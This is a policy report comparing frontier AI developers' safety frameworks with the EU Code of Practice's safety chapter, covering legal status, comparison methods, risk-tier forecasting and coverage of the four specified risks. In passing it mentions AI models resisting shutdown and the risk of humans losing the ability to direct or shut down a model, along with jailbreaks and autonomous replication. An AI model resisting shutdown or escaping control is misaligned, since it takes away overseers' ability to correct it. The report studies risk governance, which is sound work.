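# How AI developers' safety frameworks compare with the safety chapter of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

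## The Code's safety chapter and the frameworks it is compared with

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the base for many other products. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, published it on 10 July 2025. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it is meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models, but the Safety and Security chapter (the "safety chapter") applies only to developers of the most capable ones.

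Several of those developers had written similar documents before the Code existed. Since 2023, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies on severe risks that name the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will add if a test finds one. These developer frameworks are promises that each company wrote for itself, while outside experts wrote the safety chapter with the EU AI Act in mind.

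### The duties in the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets four duties for a company that provides a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Risk thresholds, deadlines in days and report templates come from the Code, not from Article 55.

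The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this risk can't be measured directly, the Act uses training computation as a proxy and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

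The experts who drafted the safety chapter did not expect the proxy to remain adequate for long. In a statement issued with the AI Office's final text, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, the makers of models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, then among the most advanced. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a fast way to contest the presumption. Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, put the number of models already above the threshold at about 33 in *From Code to Compliance* and saw a notable discrepancy with the drafters' intention. But one company can have several models above the threshold, so 33 models do not necessarily mean that the rules covered more than 15 companies.

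The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out when the duties take effect. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, date from 2 August 2026. Fines for a breach can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, and much of the published material available for comparison comes from that year or earlier.

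### The drafting and the ten Commitments

The EU AI Act's *Article 56* gave the AI Office the job of getting codes of practice written, with a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, and by Prović's account more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented over four rounds. Three working groups, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, produced the safety chapter. Their third draft, in March 2025, had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version came out ten weeks late and has ten, each with numbered Measures that spell out what a signatory will do:

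1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how the company manages systemic risk, and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose and write scenarios for each.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them.
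5. Build safety mitigations that hold up when people try to get around them.
6. Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report justifying the decision to release the model.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with the resources to match.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
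10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries where necessary.

Commitments 2 to 6 form a loop, which Measure 1.2 lays out in four steps. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security mitigations and returns to identification. Suppose tests show that a new model helps with cyberattacks more than the company has defined as acceptable. The company might add a filter that blocks such requests, but before releasing the model it would have to repeat the assessment with the filter in place and find the remaining risk acceptable.

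A signatory must complete the whole loop at least once before it puts the model on the market. It must repeat the loop if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for release has been materially weakened and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. In between, it runs lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points" it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. Monitoring after release and incident reports provide further evidence, and a bad result from any of these sources can make a deeper assessment necessary. The signatory reports the outcome to the AI Office in the Model Report.

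The document required by Commitment 1, the Framework with a capital F, is the closest relative of the developers' own policies. Besides a general description of the company's processes, it must contain:

- the trigger points for lighter testing, with reasons;
- the criteria for acceptable risk, including "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels defined at least in terms of what a model can do;
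- an outline of the mitigations that each tier calls for;
- an estimate of when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- an account of whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed;
- the allocation of responsibility inside the company, and the procedure for updating the Framework.

The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months.

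Companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must choose beforehand. They can still change this tolerance later, because Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to revise its Framework if it records how and why, but the regulator will see the change. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the requirement to choose beforehand somewhat reassuring, but slightly overstated its effect by arguing that it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near.

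### What adherence is worth in law

The Code does not offer a "presumption of conformity", though it is commonly described that way, including in the same CSET article. The article uses the term to mean that EU regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with one "grants providers the presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The article attaches no such presumption to codes, but it covers codes and standards in neighbouring sentences, which may explain why their legal effects are confused. Consistent with this, the Code's objectives state that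 adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The EU clarified the legal status of codes of practice when it amended the Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and is not an operative rule, but this one agrees with the plain wording of Article 55.

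If a case is contested, a company with a presumption of compliance is treated as compliant unless the regulator shows otherwise, while a signatory of the Code offers its adherence as evidence for the Commission to weigh. In principle, the Commission could find that a company had followed every Measure and still fallen short of Article 55. It could also find that a company had complied without signing, since the Act lets non-signatories demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, which refused to sign, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, have the same statutory duties as companies that signed the whole Code.

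The benefits of signing are mostly administrative. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, and Prović expected that those other ways might attract closer scrutiny. These are good reasons to sign, but they do not make the Code a safe harbour.

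It was also somewhat unclear whether the Code had been properly approved. Article 56(6) originally provided for two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, were to assess whether a code adequately covered the Act's duties. The Commission could also approve a code through a formal implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union". CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. CSET had treated the implementing act as a step still to come, but the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed the Commission's power to adopt one. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion,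 and publishes the result. Recital 41 confirms that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed this assessment, although Article 55(2) still contains the older phrase "approved code of practice".

The binding requirements are the four duties in Article 55, and the Code describes one accepted way of meeting them. So a company does not break the law merely because its published framework lacks something in the Code.

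### The developers' own frameworks

Developer frameworks predate the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The French developer Mistral signed the Code but is not on that list, so it has no framework to compare with the Code, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

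Most of the twelve documents centre on a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it has a specified dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher "Critical" threshold covers models that could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Conditional promises are attractive because they let a company commit to safeguards without having to predict when an ability will appear.

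Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets them by identifying the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities each path requires. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario leading to one. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which most of the others avoid. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds.

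METR identified nine common elements and counted how many companies had each. All nine have some counterpart in the safety chapter:

| Element of developer frameworks | Companies, out of 12 | Nearest part of the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measure 4.1 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Commitment 6 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Commitment 5 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Measure 4.2 |
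| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Measure 4.2 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Measure 1.2 |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 | Commitment 8 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | Measure 1.3 |

The counts show only whether an element is present, so a company that mentions outside oversight in one vague sentence scores the same as one that names an auditor. The Code also requires reports to a regulator (Commitment 7) and incident reporting (Commitment 9), which are not among METR's nine elements, though individual companies may still have addressed either one.

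Prović describes the Code as building on an existing international consensus, and its Framework as mirroring the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had, with added specificity "such as pre-defining risk thresholds". Thresholds are not the best example of what the Code adds, because nine of the twelve companies had their own by the end of 2025. The conditions the Code attaches to them are newer. Each risk tier must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the company must justify its tiers and forecast when its models will reach the next one.

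Developers revise their safety frameworks often, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next, so a claim about what a framework contains needs a version and a date. In December 2025, METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It also used Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, for which it gave no version numbers. A change between versions might be a response to either the Code or California's Senate Bill 53. The California law requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, so a company subject to both could add a passage to satisfy either.

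## What counts as a gap, and how comparisons are made

Even with a version and a date attached, the claim that a company falls short of the Code can mean four different things:

- The company's document does not address a requirement.
- The document addresses it, but offers less than the Code asks for.
- The company does not do what the requirement describes.
- The company is breaking the law.

A gap is a requirement of the Code that the compared document omits or addresses inadequately. The term does not cover a company's conduct or whether it has broken the law, though people often confuse these with gaps in documents. For example, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. Its title refers to what companies do, but the index's tables on safety frameworks mostly record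 what companies have written.

An omission is the easiest kind of gap to establish, since anyone can search a published document. Deciding whether a passage is adequate takes judgement, but people who disagree can at least refer to the same text.

Developers' conduct is much harder to judge from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks are still limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardised external audits. Public evidence can be enough when the promised action is itself public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The timing complicates this example, because xAI released Grok 4 in July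 2025 and did not finalise the framework until August.

More often the evidence is ambiguous. In 2022 Anthropic described its open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If a later framework doesn't mention the practice, Anthropic may have dropped it or just not written it down.

Public documents alone cannot show that a company is breaking the law, since the Code is only one way to comply. If a framework omits a measure, a critic alleging a violation of Article 55 would still have to show that the company doesn't take that measure in practice and that nothing else it does fulfils the legal duty.

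### Which document to read

Someone comparing a framework with the Code can also look for a requirement in the wrong place. Measure 1.1 requires a list of specific items, such as the acceptance criteria, but otherwise requires only a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, interprets this description as covering Commitments 2 to 6, which run from identifying risks to securing the model.

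METR cites the Code's glossary to support its reading of "systemic risk mitigations", but that reading looks too narrow, because the glossary also includes "governance mitigations" under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. On that wording, a Framework has a gap if it never mentions incident reporting, but not if it mentions it without repeating the Code's deadlines in days, because a high-level description need not go into that much detail.

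The difference between confidential and public documents is a bigger problem. The AI Office gets the unredacted Framework under Measure 1.4, but the public may get much less. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" than models with an established safety record, it does not have to publish even the summary.

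It is therefore easier to disprove a gap from public documents than to prove one. If a published framework contains the required passage, the AI Office's copy probably does too. If the passage is missing, the company may never have written it, or may have removed it before publication.

Some companies also have more than one document that could be compared with the Code. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored only the older policy, which they considered more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers both. According to its summaries, the capability thresholds in version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy leave out cyberattacks, while the Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers for them. A reader who checked only the Responsible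 Scaling Policy would therefore have wrongly reported a gap on cyberattacks, a risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

### Comparisons that start from the Code

METR wrote its example framework from the Code's text, with blanks for a company to fill in. It published the framework in August 2025 and revised it in November. The November version has a key that separates wording derived from the Code, wording derived from California's Senate Bill 53, and wording taken directly from neither. Readers can use the key to tell which sentences a company would need and which reflect METR's own choices.

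A company can use different risk tiers from METR's without having a gap, as long as its tiers are measurable. For example, METR's tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The Code requires a measurable tier, but METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this one and that developers should feel free to choose others.

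METR warns in the November version of its example framework that it does not believe the text is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's own assessment a signatory that copied the text would fall short. The example framework works best as a checklist. It doesn't assess any company, so it contains no findings about gaps.

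The Future of Life Institute's tables from November 2025, including *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), list Code requirements in the left column and eight named companies beside them. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the cells summarise the company's framework. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute reports in most cells that it found no public framework. One table, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), keeps the Code column but lists models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 instead of frameworks, so it is closer to a comparison of conduct.

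These tables are the closest thing to a mapping between the Code and the frameworks, but they have several weaknesses. Their row headings match those of the 2026 edition rather than following the Code. The institute took that edition's structure from SaferAI, the research organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study. It then placed Code requirements beside the headings where they seemed to fit, so a requirement that fits no heading can be left out.

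The left column also paraphrases the Code, sometimes in ways that change the requirement. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) paraphrases this as a duty to implement appropriate mitigations along the model's lifecycle, which is roughly the wording of Commitment 5. This omits robustness, the part of the requirement that a company is most likely to fail. In the table on risk identification, evaluations "should" include open-ended testing, whereas Measure 3.2 uses the firmer "will ensure".

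Sometimes the two sides of a row in a comparison table concern different things. The transparency row in the Future of Life Institute's governance table puts the duty to send Model Reports to the AI Office beside what companies promise to tell the public. A company could publish very little and still give the AI Office everything it asks for. The row omits Measure 10.2, which deals with publication.

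The Google DeepMind column of the same table is labelled "Frontier Safety Framework (3.0)", but its cells on decision-making, advice and oversight describe version 2.0. The institute marks these cells as such, but a reader can't tell whether version 3.0 kept those arrangements. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued newer documents than those in the November tables. Only OpenAI's and xAI's documents were unchanged.

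The July 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies and adds three US state laws to the left column. Its layout also shows how easily a crosswalk can mislead. Measure 4.1, on measurable risk tiers, is in a row about risk tolerance, where the Google DeepMind cell contains only the company's implicit distinction between "severe" harm and "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the real counterpart to the Code's tiers, are one row lower, next to the state laws. Someone reading straight across would conclude that Google DeepMind had almost nothing to match Measure 4.1.

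The tables in the Future of Life Institute's index are evidence for a panel of seven experts, who give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. The institute does not claim that the index measures conformity with the Code, and it tells the experts to treat the legal material as context, not as a scoring guide. The experts decide how much weight each indicator deserves. In the 2026 grades for safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. None of these four has a published framework, so the difference between their grades must come from something other than a framework's text.

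### Comparisons that start somewhere else

METR's *Common Elements* works in the opposite direction from the tables, starting from the companies' policies. It quotes each policy's passages on the nine elements, then adds the matching extracts from the Code and Senate Bill 53. Because it quotes both the policies and the legal texts, usually with page numbers for the companies' documents, readers can check a match without relying on a summary.

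METR first published the comparison in August 2024, almost a year before the final Code, and chose elements that the policies of the time had in common. The method can therefore show that the Code requires more than the companies' policies do on a shared subject, but it is bad at finding requirements that the companies had never thought of, which are the most likely gaps.

The SaferAI study uses a standard that comes from neither the Code nor the companies. Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to the twelve published frameworks. That makes 780 separate scores, for which they publish their reasoning and the relevant quotations. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

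- risk identification;
- risk analysis and evaluation;
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring;
- risk governance.

Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it partially addresses it, and 50% if its approach is structured but lacks important parts. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

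In the study's latest version, revised in 2026, overall scores run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI is second with 33%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. They note that some resemble provisions of the Code, but leave a proper mapping between the two to future work. These figures therefore do not measure compliance with the Code, and Anthropic's score does not show that it meets about a third of it.

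SaferAI's criteria and the Code differ widely on risk tolerance. To meet SaferAI's criteria, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. All twelve companies score below 25% on this. The Code allows companies to define their tiers by model capabilities alone, and Measure 4.1 makes risk estimates optional. A company could therefore define its tiers as the Code requires and still score poorly on SaferAI's criteria.

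Small differences in the scores also mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about where "partially addressed" ends. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company gets credit even for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

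Stelling and colleagues' ranking also differs from those of broader assessments. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks. Other assessments also count things like published safety research.

The study is still the most careful of these comparisons, and its quotations are a good starting point for checking a particular requirement. But its percentages measure how company frameworks compare with practice in older and more cautious industries, rather than with the Code.

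### One requirement in detail: forecasting the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 requires a company to forecast, for every risk for which it has defined tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far. Measure 4.1 makes tiers compulsory for four risks (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation), so a complete Framework needs at least four forecasts.

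The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may use forecasts they have produced together. They must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. It covers when a company will have the model, not when it will sell it, so an honest estimate could reveal a good deal about unreleased work. Under Measure 3.5, signatories also make "best efforts" to gather relevant information from models already in use.

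METR's cyber tier can illustrate such an estimate. Suppose a company's best model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take an expert two hours, and that this length has been doubling every six months. Reaching eight hours would take two more doublings, or about a year. If the doubling time could plausibly be four to eight months, the estimate becomes eight to sixteen months. The main assumption is that the trend will continue, and one uncertainty is whether the tests capture everything the model can do. A few sentences like these for each risk would give the AI Office a forecast to check against later models.

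Of the comparisons above, only METR's example framework deals with this requirement directly. In its section "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", the company gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its current tier. This is more than the Code requires, so a company that gave a justified range without percentiles would have no gap, even though it would not match METR's example.

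The other methods are little help. None of METR's nine common elements is a forecast. The closest is the timing of evaluations, which covers when a company will run its tests, not when it expects a model to reach the next tier. The left column of the Future of Life Institute's November tables on risk identification and governance does not include the duty to forecast. SaferAI's overall scores average 65 criteria, so they can't be used to check whether one particular passage exists.

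The index's July 2026 summaries do show what some frameworks contain that comes near a forecast:

| Company | Documents | Nearest matter in the summaries | What Measure 1.1 would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and Frontier Compliance Framework | Two capability tiers for each of four risks; risk reports every three to six months | When Anthropic expects to pass the tiers it has reached |
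| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical threshold | The forecast itself, with its assumptions |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Alert thresholds, set slightly below the main ones, which warn that a model may soon reach them | An estimate made before any test sets off the alert |

OpenAI's wording comes closest to a forecast, since the company can't apply its rule without making forecasts, but the wording doesn't give one. Google DeepMind's alerts are a sensible way to get early warning, but they respond to test results and don't commit the company to any date. For Anthropic, the summaries describe the tiers an estimate would refer to but don't include an estimate.

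The summaries are not enough to report a gap in any of the three frameworks, because their compilers were filling in rows on other subjects and had no particular reason to record a timeline. To establish an omission, someone would have to search the full text of each framework for a date, a range or a probability, and record which version they searched.

Even a careful search that found no estimate would show only that the public document lacks one. Timelines for unreleased models are the kind of sensitive commercial information that Measure 10.2 lets a company remove from the public version. OpenAI's public framework dates from April 2025, three months before the final Code, so any estimate it wrote for the AI Office could well be in a separate document. The AI Office can check the unredacted Frameworks.

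## Which risks must be covered, and how they must be estimated

Commitments 2 and 3 of the safety chapter cover the identification and analysis of risks. A company's tiers, safeguards and forecasts all depend on this work.

### The four specified risks and the search for others

Appendix 1.4 of the AI Office's text names four risks that every signatory must address:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** a model enables attacks or accidents involving such materials, for example by making weapons easier for malicious people to develop.
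- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

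Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond these four. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories must also consider incidents involving their own and similar models, and three kinds of risk source: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances of its use, such as its access to tools.

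Each candidate must then meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Suppose a company lists harm to users' mental health. It can drop the risk if it concludes that older, weaker chatbots cause the same harm. If it keeps the risk, it must write scenarios, run tests and make an estimate, as it does for the four specified risks. Companies therefore have a lot of discretion over the additional risks but can't drop any of the four.

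### From a scenario to an estimate

A risk scenario describes how a model could lead to harm. For example, a cyber offence scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records for ransom. Under Measure 2.2, the company decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, as long as both the number and the detail are appropriate.

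In risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, the company then works out the pathway in more detail. For the hospital attack, the group has to get past the model's safeguards, find a weakness in the network, exploit it unnoticed and reach the records. Breaking the attack into steps shows where the model's help would matter most, and so what the company should test.

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art tests, and Appendix 3 sets standards for them. The results must be accurate and reproducible, and must reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the risk scenario. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Under Measure 3.1, the company also gathers information that doesn't depend on a particular model, such as records of past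 incidents and interviews with experts.

All this informs the estimate of probability and severity under Measure 3.4. A test score measures a capability, but a risk estimate also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how much damage would follow. In an invented example, two companies have models that each solve 60% of the same set of hacking challenges. Company A sells its model only to 50 vetted security firms, while Company B offers its to anyone.

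| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60% | 60% |
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 0.1 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened | 5% | 5% |
| Expected extra attacks per year | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Damage per attack | €100 million | €100 million |
| Expected damage per year | €50,000 | €10 million |

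Company B should expect one extra attack every ten years and Company A one every 2,000 years, although their models have the same score. Severity can also change while the model stays the same. If hospitals kept offline backups that cut the damage per attack to €20 million, Company B's expected damage would fall to €2 million a year.

### The gaps reported in 2025

Two days after the AI Office published the Code, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI compared it with existing practice in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks. For example, he said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy omitted manipulation and Meta's framework omitted loss of control.

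Papadatos was right about Meta, whose framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to METR. He slightly overstated the case against Anthropic, because version 2.2 of its policy did mention highly persuasive models. But the policy still did not cover this risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

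His general claim was out of date within about ten weeks. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 22 September 2025, added harmful manipulation (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). By December, only Google DeepMind's policy, of the twelve in METR's list, named all four risks in some form. NVIDIA's was the only other policy to list manipulation, and it did not list loss of control.

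Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. For risk identification as a whole, the median score was 16% and the peer ceiling was 47%.

SaferAI's criterion for unknown risks focuses on open-ended red-teaming of the model. In the Code, Measure 2.1 requires a search for further systemic risks, while Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to understand each risk the company has already identified. A low score from SaferAI is good evidence of a gap under Measure 3.2 but weaker evidence of one under Measure 2.1, because the search for further risks could rely on research and expert advice instead. Meta's framework, for example, provided for workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes.

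Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, observed that companies other than Meta also almost never described their scenarios. One of Meta's scenarios has small groups with low or moderate skills carrying out complex laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute found no lists of scenarios in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without descriptions of the scenarios, outsiders cannot easily judge whether a capability threshold is set at the right level.

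Papadatos wrote that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds, and so estimated capabilities rather than risks. Campos thought that some companies had probably estimated risks internally but kept the estimates private for fear of bad publicity.

Papadatos and Campos both co-wrote the SaferAI study, so these criticisms are not independent. But METR and the Future of Life Institute compiled their tables separately, and those tables support the findings on missing risks and scenarios.

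### What the frameworks cover now

OpenAI also added a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework. The table below uses the new OpenAI document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as Anthropic described it in July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The other nine rows follow METR's list of December 2025. Meta has since issued a newer framework. A dash means the list does not name the risk.

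| Company | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, mainly biological and chemical | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes | Named, but no tiers or estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, as misalignment and automated AI research | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | – | Yes | – |
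| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | As advanced autonomy | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Automated AI research only | Yes | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological | – | Yes | – |
| Magic | Biological | As autonomous replication and automated AI research | Yes | – |
| Naver | Biochemical weapons, as an example | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | – | – | Malware | – |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now name all four risks, so the omissions that Papadatos reported no longer apply to them. Anthropic appears to have added manipulation recently. Its summary of the risks covered by its Frontier Compliance Framework did not include manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, but the July 2026 description does. The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still do not cover manipulation.

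OpenAI's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN risk repeat the Code's almost word for word, but its treatment of manipulation falls well short of Commitment 3. OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for every identified risk, and manipulation is always one of them. This finding is firmer than most based on gaps in public documents, because OpenAI says outright that it does not yet make the estimate.

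OpenAI's coverage of nuclear and radiological risk is also limited, since its upper CBRN tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that a weapon requires materials that are hard to obtain. These are good reasons to expect a low risk, but a company can still measure related skills without handling secret information, and the Code lists such "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of test methods.

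None of the three companies lists a fifth systemic risk from the open search. Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks and continues to look for other domains. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but outside its two frameworks. The companies may have considered further risks and found that those risks did not meet the Code's definition, but the public lists do not show how they decided.

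### The dispute over manipulation

Manipulation is the risk that companies have been slowest to accept. One objection is that nobody knows how to measure it well. A tester can check whether a model gives correct instructions for a cyberattack, but persuasion depends on the audience, and a change of opinion in an experiment may not last or affect behaviour. Google DeepMind calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals better with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, than testing beforehand.

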